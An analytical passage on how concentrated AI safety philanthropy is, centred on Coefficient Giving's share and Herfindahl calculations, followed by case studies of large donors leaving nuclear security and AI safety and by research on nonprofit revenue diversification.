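These are impressive results for a programme that started with $250,000, but they were reported by MATS and its main funder. Berger also discloses in the letter that his wife joined the MATS staff in December. MATS rejects about 19 out of 20 applicants, so its alumni were likely to do well even without the programme, and some would have gone into AI safety anyway. A better test would compare the applicants MATS only just accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

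### How fast the money has grown

Anyone adding up Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has to choose among three overlapping sets of figures.

| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants by the technical AI safety team | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Public grant lists of two funds, for AI and for catastrophic risks generally | – | $409 million | $287 million so far |

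The first row comes from the 2025 letter and the second from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The third is a count from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which was last updated on 1 November. The second row appears to omit policy work, so the true total for 2025 may well exceed $409 million.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) more than tripled its technical team's spending in 2025 because it had changed its mind about the value of technical research. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it admitted that it had been slow to see how much more useful this research was becoming as AI improved. It was glad that an independent fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), had paid for some of the work in the meantime. But AISTOF gave only about $15 million in 2025, so it could hardly have made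 up for the larger funder's hesitation.

In March 2026 Coefficient Giving warned that its AI grants might not rise dramatically that year. By September it was on course to commit over $1 billion. It committed $352 million in August alone, compared with the about $336 million Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in total up to about 2023.

Coefficient Giving says its staff now expect powerful AI sooner than they did before. It also wants organisations to grow early enough to use a possible large increase in funding from new donors, since hiring and planning take time.

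Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Only two other funders on Manifund's list expect to give away more than that in the whole year. Approval has become quicker, and a typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute 12 days after the first conversation. Quick approval makes sense if there is little time left, but having fewer approvers also means that fewer people might notice a mistake.

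The billion is a total of commitments, much of which will be spent later. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Kairos, which runs programmes to bring people into the field, raised $50 million for two years. Coefficient Giving announced $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, but Epoch AI's *Funders* shows $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, a third of the announced sum. Counting commitments therefore overstates the funding that will appear in grantees' accounts for 2026 and understates it for later years.

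### The Herfindahl index

Manifund's bulletin lists 13 funders. Its amounts, in millions of dollars, mix grant records with guesses based on public information.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
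| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools more than a dozen donors | – | 100 |
| SFF | Distributes money from Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant process shared by several donors | 0 | 45 |
| AISTOF | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
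| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | – | 10 |
| Manifund | Crowdfunding site | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the LTFF | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of the $566 million given for AI safety, or 72%. The other funders combined gave $157 million across all kinds of AI safety work, the same amount as Coefficient Giving's technical team alone.

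The Herfindahl index is the sum of each funder's squared percentage share, so a field with one funder scores 10,000 and a field with ten equal funders scores 1,000. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's 72.2% share accounts for about 5,218 points. Longview's 10.6% adds 112, and the other six funders with recorded giving add fewer than 80 combined. The total is about 5,400, close to the 5,000 that a field with two equal funders would score.

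Coefficient Giving's expected share falls to 54% in 2026. Its giving more than doubles, but giving by other donors grows even faster. The index drops to about 3,300, close to its value for three equal donors.

US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Regulators chose that number for companies that might raise prices, which donors don't do, so it is only a rough marker here. Still, the field is far above it. The index adds up the squares of each funder's percentage share, so it can't fall below about 1,800 while any one funder has more than 42.4%. If Coefficient Giving gives $1 billion, its share would fall that low only if the other funders gave over $500 million more than they expect to.

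### How far to trust the calculation

Some of the inputs are weak. The OpenAI Foundation has published no list of AI safety grants, and its $250 million is an estimate based on its announced plans. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give to all its causes, which include animal welfare. Manifund takes Longview's $200 million from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. The summer version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) had instead doubled Longview's half-year increase and got about $350 million.

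Other inputs overlap. BlueDot, for example, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and took over one of its grant programmes in September 2026, yet it counts as a separate funder. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of SFF's 2026 grants and about $5 million of the first round at Lightcone Commons, where Tallinn is also giving about $10 million. Recalculating the index for 2026 under different assumptions gives these results:

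| Assumption | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Figures as listed | 54% | 3,300 |
| Leave out the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 4,200 |
| Count Longview at $350 million | 50% | 3,000 |
| Credit Moskovitz's and Tallinn's gifts to them, whatever the channel | 56% | 3,500 |

None of these changes affects the conclusion, but the last one raises the question of whether to count donors or the people who choose the grants. SFF and Lightcone Commons rely on outside evaluators, so Coefficient Giving's staff do not decide how Moskovitz's money there is spent. Donors who follow Coefficient Giving's advice, however, still count as independent. Counting donors is the right approach for someone worried that the money might run out. Checking for a shared blind spot requires counting the people who choose the grants, and no public record is good enough for that.

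The grant lists are also incomplete and keep changing. Coefficient Giving's technical team reports more than 200 grants for 2025, but the public list for its entire AI fund has only 189. The 2026 list lacks the publicly known $160 million for Resolution. Over two weeks in September, the recorded 2025 total for the smaller of Coefficient Giving's two funds fell from $97 million to $85 million. Coefficient Giving had also renamed its AI programme in October 2025, from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", so a search under one name can miss grants filed under the other. The new name also covers grants to realise the benefits of AI, although Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) says that the vast majority still address catastrophic risks.

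Manifund also runs a database, Trace, that covers $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders. Manifund warns that an AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some fund totals are guesses. Trace lists an estimated $47 million for AISTOF over the fund's lifetime but itemises only 9% of it. The number of funders also doesn't show how concentrated the funding is, because hundreds of small donors barely change a concentration index that squares each funder's share.

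The same problem appears in the accounts of a single grantee. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, announced commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from a "diverse group" of organisations and named five principal supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a three-year grant of $28.7 million from one of them, Open Philanthropy, in September 2025. If the announced total includes that grant, as the dates suggest, Open Philanthropy supplied up to 95% of the money.

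FAR.AI's other four supporters are not fully separate from Open Philanthropy or from each other. Open Philanthropy has funded one of them, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Another is the AI Safety Fund, a pool of just over $10 million whose donors included Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The other two are Schmidt Sciences itself and SFF, which gives away Tallinn's money.

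### Adding companies and governments

Everything so far concerns money that outsiders can apply for or hope to receive. AI companies and governments also employ safety researchers, and Coefficient Giving looks much less dominant when that spending is included.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that four companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture) spent $32 million a year on safety research around 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate multiplies the likely size of each safety team by the cost of an employee, taken as twice the salary to cover offices, computing and other expenses. The overview also adds $11 million for academic research in 2023, nearly all of it from a programme of the US National Science Foundation. Including company and academic spending lowers Open Philanthropy's share of the 2023 total from 57% to about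 37%.

Even that public programme was partly philanthropic. The National Science Foundation announced $20 million over two years, of which Open Philanthropy provided $5 million.

The British government was the first to spend on a larger scale. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That was roughly as much as all the 2023 spending above, though it was not one year's budget. By 2025 the institute reported funding of about £66 million a year, or close to $90 million. In 2024 Congress allotted up to $10 million for its much smaller American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Adding both organizations to the 2025 list reduces Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 62% and the index from 5,400 to about 4,100.

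Company spending probably matters more, but no company on the list publishes a safety research budget. If the companies together spent more than about $155 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would be less than half of the combined total. That sum would pay for fewer than 260 researchers at $600,000 each, the post's figure for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. The leading companies very probably employed more than that, and they also use a lot of computing power. So Coefficient Giving probably supplied less than half of all the money spent on AI safety in 2025, while supplying most of the money available to independent groups.

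The relevant share depends on the question. A company's safety team counts as much as a nonprofit's when measuring the amount of research on keeping AI under control. But nobody can ask such a team to pay for a critical audit of its employer, and the company can reassign the team at any time. One funder still has more than half the money available to someone starting an independent watchdog.

Newer public programmes often combine public and private money. The British institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for outside research, has backing from Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, which do not publish their individual contributions. ARIA, a British government research agency, joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and two other funders in a funding call worth up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. In October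 2026 the chip company NVIDIA promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year.

The American programme AI Forge is closer to ordinary public funding. The military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its current round offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpreting and controlling AI. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than a hundred times the size of one of these awards.

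Governments have taken up some work that donors paid for first. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supported Redwood's early research on AI control and Cybench, a test of AI hacking skills. According to its 2025 appeal for more funders, the British institute now does similar control research, and Cybench has become a standard tool for testing models before release. This is Open Philanthropy's own account, but it fits the idea that donors can test work for governments to adopt. Even so, the donor has not been able to withdraw, and its grants have grown much faster than the public programmes.

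### A comparison with climate change

Open Philanthropy argued in 2025 that AI safety was still underfunded compared with climate change. Philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023. Open Philanthropy estimated that this was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

That 20-to-1 ratio implies that AI safety received $450 million to $750 million in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with Manifund's list, which totals only $566 million for 2025, even after Coefficient Giving had roughly doubled its grants. Open Philanthropy may have used a broader definition or known about private grants. On Manifund's figures, the gap would have been wider than 20 to 1 in 2024, but it has since shrunk quickly. If climate giving has stayed at its 2023 level, it is now about five to eight times the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026.

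AI safety receives less from donors than climate work does, but this does not mean it needs as much. Climate donors have a much larger economy to change and many more organisations to fund. AI safety is still short of people who can spend money well, and Coefficient Giving says that staff time, not money, mainly limits its impact.

Public attention to AI hasn't brought in many new donors either. According to the summer bulletin, all the large funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Beckers has since launched a fund with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, but at roughly $10 million a year it hardly changes the index.

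### What a grant record leaves out

Annual totals in a grant database count every dollar given to AI safety equally, whether or not it was well spent. They include the $30 million that Open Philanthropy committed in 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, under its programme on risks from AI. A commenter on *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser, calls that grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Others may judge it differently.

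Dollar shares can also understate what small funders contribute, particularly when they find projects before a large funder does. In August 2023, four people with small budgets to give away on Manifund, including Kidd of MATS, gave a total of $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. The group later merged with Resolution, which then received its $160 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). The early grants totaled less than a thousandth of that amount, but they may have mattered more to Timaeus's survival. Manifund chose this example while raising money for more such grants, so it is a success story rather than a typical result.

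The records also cannot show what other donors would have paid if Coefficient Giving had not funded the work. Muehlhauser, who works there, says that money from other sources is scarcer, which is one reason good organisations that want several funders can still be short of cash. But other money would be scarce whether other donors had no interest in the work or were leaving it to Coefficient Giving.

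Grant records can be misleading even when an effort to diversify funding succeeds. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees wanted less than half of their money to come from any one source, so each dollar from a new donor could let them accept about one more from Good Ventures. A database would list the two dollars as separate gifts from independent donors, although the second depended on the first.

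## What happened when large funders left

A large donor's departure can serve as a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing almost as cleanly as a deliberate experiment would. It works best if the donor left suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the field.

If a foundation gives three years' notice, its grantees start looking for money at once, some of their staff find other jobs, and other donors revise their plans. These changes begin before the last grant runs out, so there is no clear date for a before-and-after comparison. The donor's reason for leaving also matters, because a donor who leaves over a field's lack of progress may have reached a conclusion that other donors share, whereas a donor's bankruptcy is not evidence about the grantees' work.

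### MacArthur's decision

The MacArthur Foundation set up its nuclear programme in 1984 and made nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million over the next four decades, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Carnegie Corporation of New York, another long-standing funder, gave a little over $160 million in about the same period.

In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear security one of its four "Big Bets", time-limited programmes with ambitious goals. The programme aimed to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, told Inside Philanthropy that people had been working on this since the 1960s and that it was unrealistic to expect a transformation in five to ten years.

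ORS Impact, a consulting firm that evaluated the programme for MacArthur, found that grantees had supplied credible policy ideas and helped keep communication open between rival governments, but that there was "not a clear line of sight" to the strategy's goals in the time allowed. According to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding*, the foundation published this evaluation in February 2021 and told its grantees by email the same month that it was leaving. Most outsiders learned of the decision from Politico in July.

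The evaluation did not oblige MacArthur to leave. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* questions why the foundation did not drop the unreachable goal and put the money into the nuclear work that was going well. Changes at the foundation may partly explain the decision. John Palfrey had become president in 2019. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run another funder, the Ploughshares Fund, so the programme had lost its main advocate by the time of the strategy review late that year.

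Other foundations had been leaving for decades. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) repeats a former MacArthur official's count that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984 and 25 did by 1994. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) attributes several departures, including Ford's, Hewlett's and MacArthur's, to a lack of policy change that donors could see or measure. MacArthur's exit is therefore a poor natural experiment, because it came with long notice, in a field that was already shrinking, and partly for reasons that other donors shared.

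### How large the gap was

MacArthur estimated that it provided about 45% of philanthropic money for civil-society groups working on nuclear issues. Yet *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) put the gap left by MacArthur's exit at only about $5 million a year. Alexandra Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors that collects data on their grants.

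The 45% figure covers only the funding MacArthur was withdrawing, while the $5 million figure also accounts for new money expected from Longview Philanthropy, which was starting a nuclear programme. Toma calculated that MacArthur had given about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, or 32% of the roughly $47 million from all private donors. She then subtracted the $10 million a year that she expected from Longview, which left $5 million, or about 11% of the field's money.

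The choice of years could explain the remaining difference between 45% and 32%. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* quotes totals from the funders' database of $83.7 million for 2018 and $33.5 million for 2020. MacArthur's average of $15 million would be 18% of the first total and 45% of the second. Or MacArthur may have used a higher figure for its own funding. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* gives around $20 million a year since 2015, which would be 43% of Toma's total.

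Founders Pledge had recommended the $2,000 grant that paid for Toma's study. Its own rough calculation had suggested a gap of more than $7 million, and its *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* concluded that the gap was smaller than some press coverage implied.

These reassuring estimates depended on Longview Philanthropy. When it announced its nuclear programme, Longview said it had no set budget and would spend more as it found good opportunities. Much of the money was to come from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed five months after Toma finished her study. The collapse left Longview's programme with about $500,000 to give away in 2023. Replacing the $10 million in Toma's calculation with that figure raises the gap from $5 million a year to $14.5 million, almost as much as MacArthur had been giving.

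The replacement funding from Longview also relied on one donor, and it failed before MacArthur had finished leaving. Until then, Longview's arrival had looked like the replacement that economic theory predicts when a donor leaves.

### The closing grants

MacArthur spent about $30 million on its way out. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of this:

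- $12.8 million in flexible support for ten established organisations;
- $5.5 million to bring new people into the field;
- $4.3 million for research challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence;
- $3.1 million for work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power.

Half of the money therefore went to sustaining established groups, and the other half to newer work that would soon need another funder. I find the second half hard to defend, because MacArthur was paying to recruit people into a field whose funding it was about to cut. The evaluators note that two years gave the deterrence researchers little time to produce much. A few grantees also reported that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

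The flexible support did better. All ten established organisations tried to raise other money, and nearly half found some, although the evaluators do not say how much. When asked about the future, a couple of these grantees said their organisation or the field was in crisis, a couple felt confident, and most were anxious but hopeful. The evaluators finished their 62 interviews in July 2024, soon after the money stopped, so they could not see what eventually happened to most of these grantees.

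They advised other foundations to make a concrete exit plan at the start. MacArthur had always intended its Big Bets to be temporary, but it closed this one earlier than planned. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said that his organisation had not expected the decision and that he doubted anyone else in the field had. Nearly three years' notice made the loss easier to manage but could not make up for a lack of new donors.

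### Which organisations shrank or merged

MacArthur was giving the Arms Control Association $400,000 a year, 25% of its $1.6 million budget. It was giving Tierney's centre $335,000 a year, 28% of a budget of about $1.2 million. Tierney (2021) gave the centre's figures in *'A big blow'*, an appeal to its supporters for more donations. He called MacArthur's decision misguided and short-sighted, but later told Inside Philanthropy that the centre was "very stable" and would adjust. In November 2026 it was still publishing analysis and taking interns. Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* said that MacArthur's withdrawal "will prove and is proving disruptive".

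Global Zero, which campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, shows how hard it is to trace a closure to a particular donor. It merged with another campaign group, Beyond the Bomb, in a reorganisation that began in 2020, before MacArthur announced its exit. Global Zero's *Consolidation and Redesign* says the exit "only reinforced the need" for the change. The merged group hoped to attract new donors by making better use of its money. It has since suspended operations. Global Zero describes the preceding year as one of "financial uncertainty and stress" but does not name any funder. MacArthur's exit probably contributed, but the group was already worried about money when it started planning the merger.

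Toma had predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The evaluators' interviews include anecdotes of people leaving, but these are far from proof of one. She also thought that some closures would be healthy, because donors can keep a weak organisation on "philanthropic life-support" for years out of habit or loyalty. She may be right, but a sudden shortage of money first closes the groups with the smallest reserves or the fewest other donors. These are not necessarily the weakest, and may include newer organisations with better ideas.

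### Nuclear philanthropy in 2026

The main attempt to replace MacArthur's funding began in April 2025, when Carnegie Corporation of New York organised a consortium of donors with up to $10.2 million to give over two years. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) lists the other founding members as Founders Pledge, Longview, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The Global Challenges Foundation in Sweden joined later.

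Members share applications but decide separately what to fund, and they can receive matching money for the proposals they choose. Persbo and Seyle, who work for PAX sapiens, hope this arrangement will make giving more efficient and so attract more donors. The matching also partly avoids the problem of two donors each waiting for the other to pay, since a member's gift can bring in extra money for the project that member prefers.

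The consortium received nearly 500 applications for its first round. In January 2026 it chose 12 projects and gave them $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the consortium could fund about 8% of that amount. The recipients include MIT, the Atlantic Council and a London group that will estimate the size of China's nuclear programme from public sources.

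The consortium's grants of about $10 million over two years come to $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give annually. Carnegie, which was already funding the field, provided up to $4 million of the total. If it provided the full $4 million, the other members gave $3.1 million a year, or about a fifth of MacArthur's giving. The share of MacArthur's funding that was replaced could fall outside this range, since members also make grants separately and individual donors may have given more. For example, Carnegie announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations on the same day as the consortium's awards (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026).

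The replacement money also came late and was restricted to specific projects. MacArthur's grantmaking ended in 2023, and the consortium made its first awards in January 2026. MacArthur was known for unrestricted grants, which a group could spend on rent or salaries, whereas the consortium pays for particular projects. A group that loses $400,000 of general support and wins $400,000 for a study of nuclear weapons in space has the same income but may still have to lay off its press officer.

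Carnegie now describes itself as the largest private funder in the field. It helped fund eight of the consortium's first twelve projects, and Longview helped fund ten, so most of the winners depend on the same few donors. A second call for proposals, offering grants of $50,000 to $1 million, closed in May 2026, and decisions are due around the end of the year. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired that February without a successor.

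Governments have not filled the gap. Persbo and Seyle write that many groups turned to governments for money when foundations left in the 2000s, but that this money later shrank too. Toma notes that the US government spends $63.4 billion a year on nuclear forces, and she thinks private donors are needed partly to provide a check on it. Because a defence ministry is unlikely to fund its own critics, it makes little sense for donors to leave such a field in the hope that the government will take over, though Buchanan's reasoning might recommend doing so.

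### The FTX Future Fund

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is much closer to an outside shock. The fund launched in February 2022 to support work on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. Sam Bankman-Fried, who grew rich by founding the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed it. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year.

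By June the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its staff were testing ways to give money away quickly, such as an open call for applications and a scheme that gave outsiders budgets to award as they saw fit. The total had reached $160 million by 1 September, including $10 million for HelixNano, a company working on a COVID-19 vaccine.

FTX failed in November 2022 because it could not return its customers' deposits, many of which Bankman-Fried had misused. On 10 November the Future Fund's leaders resigned and told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Grantees had no notice, and the cause was unrelated to the quality of their research.

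Some of the $160 million awarded never reached the grantees. A grant from another of Bankman-Fried's foundations to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, shows how this could happen. According to Fortune, ProPublica had received a third of the $5 million, which was for reporting on pandemics, when it learned that the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold. It promised to continue the work with other money, a promise that a small research group with one donor could not have made.

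Grantees could lose even the money they had already received. American bankruptcy law often lets the administrators of a failed company recover gifts made in the previous two years, including gifts to charities that did nothing wrong, because the money should have gone to creditors. A charity that had already spent its grant might therefore have to raise the same amount again to repay it. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay FTX's administrators about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety, chose to return a $1.25 million grant.

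### How much Open Philanthropy replaced

Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on biosecurity, AI risk and the related community of donors and researchers. Grantees could apply if they had never received their money, or if they had but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual grantees move to other work. That is less than 0.5% of the Future Fund's awards, but it excludes grants to organisations, which Open Philanthropy recorded separately, so the total it gave to affected grantees is unknown.

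In the same month, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to "longtermist" causes, meaning work intended to protect the distant future, in which it included AI safety and biosecurity. When it lifted the pause, it raised its standards. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* explains that the funder had more proposals to choose from and would have to fund a smaller proportion of them. The price of Meta shares, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, had also fallen sharply.

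When the remaining donor has a fixed budget, a survey of grantees who lost their funder can overstate how much funding was replaced. Suppose Open Philanthropy has $100 million to spend on proposals worth $150 million, and the Future Fund is paying for another $50 million of work. The Future Fund collapses and its grantees apply to Open Philanthropy, which now has proposals worth $200 million but the same budget. If it funds the same share of both groups' proposals, the Future Fund's former grantees replace half of their money, or $25 million. But that $25 million would otherwise have gone to other applicants, so total spending still falls by the full $50 million.

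Something similar seems to have happened at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which also raised its standards at the end of 2022. The LTFF's *April 2023* (2023) calculates that 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would not have met the new standards. The LTFF was spending about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and by July it had only about one month's spending in reserve. The damage therefore also affected people who had never applied to the Future Fund.

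The LTFF wanted to rely less on Open Philanthropy, which offered to help by giving two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. This was a sensible way to attract other donors, but if they had given enough to claim the whole match, Open Philanthropy would still have supplied two-thirds of the money raised.

Biosecurity groups faced the same higher standards at Open Philanthropy. A company such as HelixNano could at least look for investors, which a policy institute cannot do.

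AI safety recovered and is now many times larger than it was in 2022. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because AI improved so quickly. The recovery also left the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. For a few months in 2022, until the collapse, AI safety groups had two very rich donors to approach, so a group rejected by one could still try the other.

### Good Ventures narrows its giving

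A donor can also leave part of a field while staying in the rest. In June 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna announced that Good Ventures would stop funding a handful of sub-areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that it did not plan to enter new causes in the near term. They did not publish a full list. According to grantmakers and grantees, the sub-areas included research on whether AI systems could have feelings that matter morally, the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and some projects in the rationalist community, a network of people interested in clear thinking and AI that formed around the website LessWrong.

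The couple said they wanted to focus on their main causes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz disputed that he was only worried about bad publicity. He said every unusual cause also took time and energy to defend, and he had a limited amount of both. These reasons were mostly outside the grantees' control, but they concerned how the work looked to other people, so another donor who cared about reputation might have made the same choice.

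Five per cent of a large donor's budget can be most of the funding in a small field. If a foundation gives $600 million a year, 5% is $30 million, twice what MacArthur was giving to nuclear security. Any one grantee's situation may also differ greatly from the average. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference centre used by AI safety researchers, had relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's grants. It appealed to the public for $3 million at the end of 2024 and raised enough to continue.

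Other donors replaced some of the money. Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, began a joint programme on digital sentience in 2025. Smaller animal-welfare funds took over funding for some of the work on invertebrates and wild animals. Nobody has shown how much of the original total these donors cover, and an outsider can't calculate it without a list of the grants that Good Ventures declined to renew.

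The withdrawal showed the limits of Open Philanthropy's independence. Its staff researched and recommended grants, but the money belonged to two people who could rule out a subject. A grantee in one of these areas could have an excellent proposal and a sympathetic programme officer and still get nothing from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy could recommend the work to its other donors, but in 2024 they had far less to give.

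Moskovitz has since partly worked around the problem. In 2026 he is giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, where other people choose the grants. This arrangement could support projects that he does not want to defend individually, but he can stop funding it at any time.

A partial withdrawal may be harder for other donors to interpret than a complete one. When MacArthur left, nobody could expect it to pay for the next grant. A donor who sees Good Ventures funding most of AI safety may not realise that it has stopped funding one part of the field, or may assume that its experts found something wrong there. Publishing the list of dropped areas and the reasons would have reduced both risks, but Moskovitz thought that more detail would give critics more to attack.

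### Comparing the departures

| | MacArthur | FTX Future Fund | Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share lost | A third to 45% of nuclear philanthropy | Unknown; $160 million awarded by September 2022 | Under 5% of its own giving, but much more of some sub-areas |
| Notice given | Nearly three years, with $30 million of closing grants | None | Public announcement, with no full list of sub-areas |
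| Replacement | Perhaps a fifth to a third, after about two years | Partial, and partly at other applicants' expense | Some, from new and smaller donors |
| Lasting effect | Less money, more of it tied to projects | AI safety recovered but relied more on one couple | Some groups now depend on other donors or public appeals |

The standard model of public goods predicts that if three equal donors support a good and one leaves, the other two will make up two-thirds of the lost money. MacArthur gave about a third of the total for nuclear security by Toma's count, and the consortium has replaced perhaps a third of that at most. Warm glow (the satisfaction donors get from giving itself) and differences in wealth between the donors could explain some of the shortfall. The remaining donors may also have shared MacArthur's doubts about the field. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

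The Future Fund's collapse did not reflect badly on AI safety research, so it should not have deterred other donors. But the fall in Meta's share price reduced the wealth of the most likely replacement funder at the same time. A field with many donors from different industries would have been less exposed to such a coincidence.

The departures were not independent either. The Future Fund was supposed to help replace MacArthur by paying for much of Longview's nuclear programme, so its collapse also widened the gap in nuclear security. The three departures therefore can't be averaged as if they were separate measurements. They do show that a well-informed forecast of replacement funding can go badly wrong, as Toma's did within five months through no fault of hers.

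Long notice helped MacArthur's grantees, since nearly half of the ten established groups found some other money before the programme ended, though it is unknown whether they would have found less with one year's notice. Most of what outsiders know also comes from organisations that survived, because closed groups can't answer an evaluator's questions and their former staff have little reason to publish the groups' accounts.

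## Statistical studies of charities, research grants and global health

Three departures are too few to show whether relying on one donor usually harms an organisation. Researchers who study charities in general have tax returns from more than 100,000 of them, and decades of records exist on research grants and on the Gates Foundation's work in global health.

### Charities that rely on one source

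In *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations*, Carroll and Stater (2009) asked whether American charities with several kinds of income have steadier finances. They estimated a growth trend for each charity's revenue and measured how far the revenue strayed from it. Revenue was steadier at charities that drew more evenly on contributions, investments and earned income such as fees.

A little diversification may be enough. In Ruvinsky's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*, the nonprofit consultant William Foster reads the study as showing that the first 5 or 10% of diversification matters most. He adds that 90% of organisations that reach $50 million get 90% of their money from a single source. But that figure leaves out charities that relied on one source and stayed small or closed.

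Carroll and Stater's three categories are also very broad. A charity funded by a single foundation and one funded by 10,000 individual donors would both count as relying entirely on contributions.

*Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (Chikoto and Neely, 2014) tested Foster's claim on American tax returns from 1998 to 2003 and found that charities with more concentrated income grew faster. A follow-up, *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016), covered 103,701 charities and divided their income into as many as 13 streams. The median charity grew by 25% over five years, and a charity with a single stream grew about 8 percentage points more than one with 13 equal streams. Among charities that lived mainly on donations and grants, the difference was 16 points. Diversification had no overall effect on volatility, which contradicts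 Carroll and Stater.

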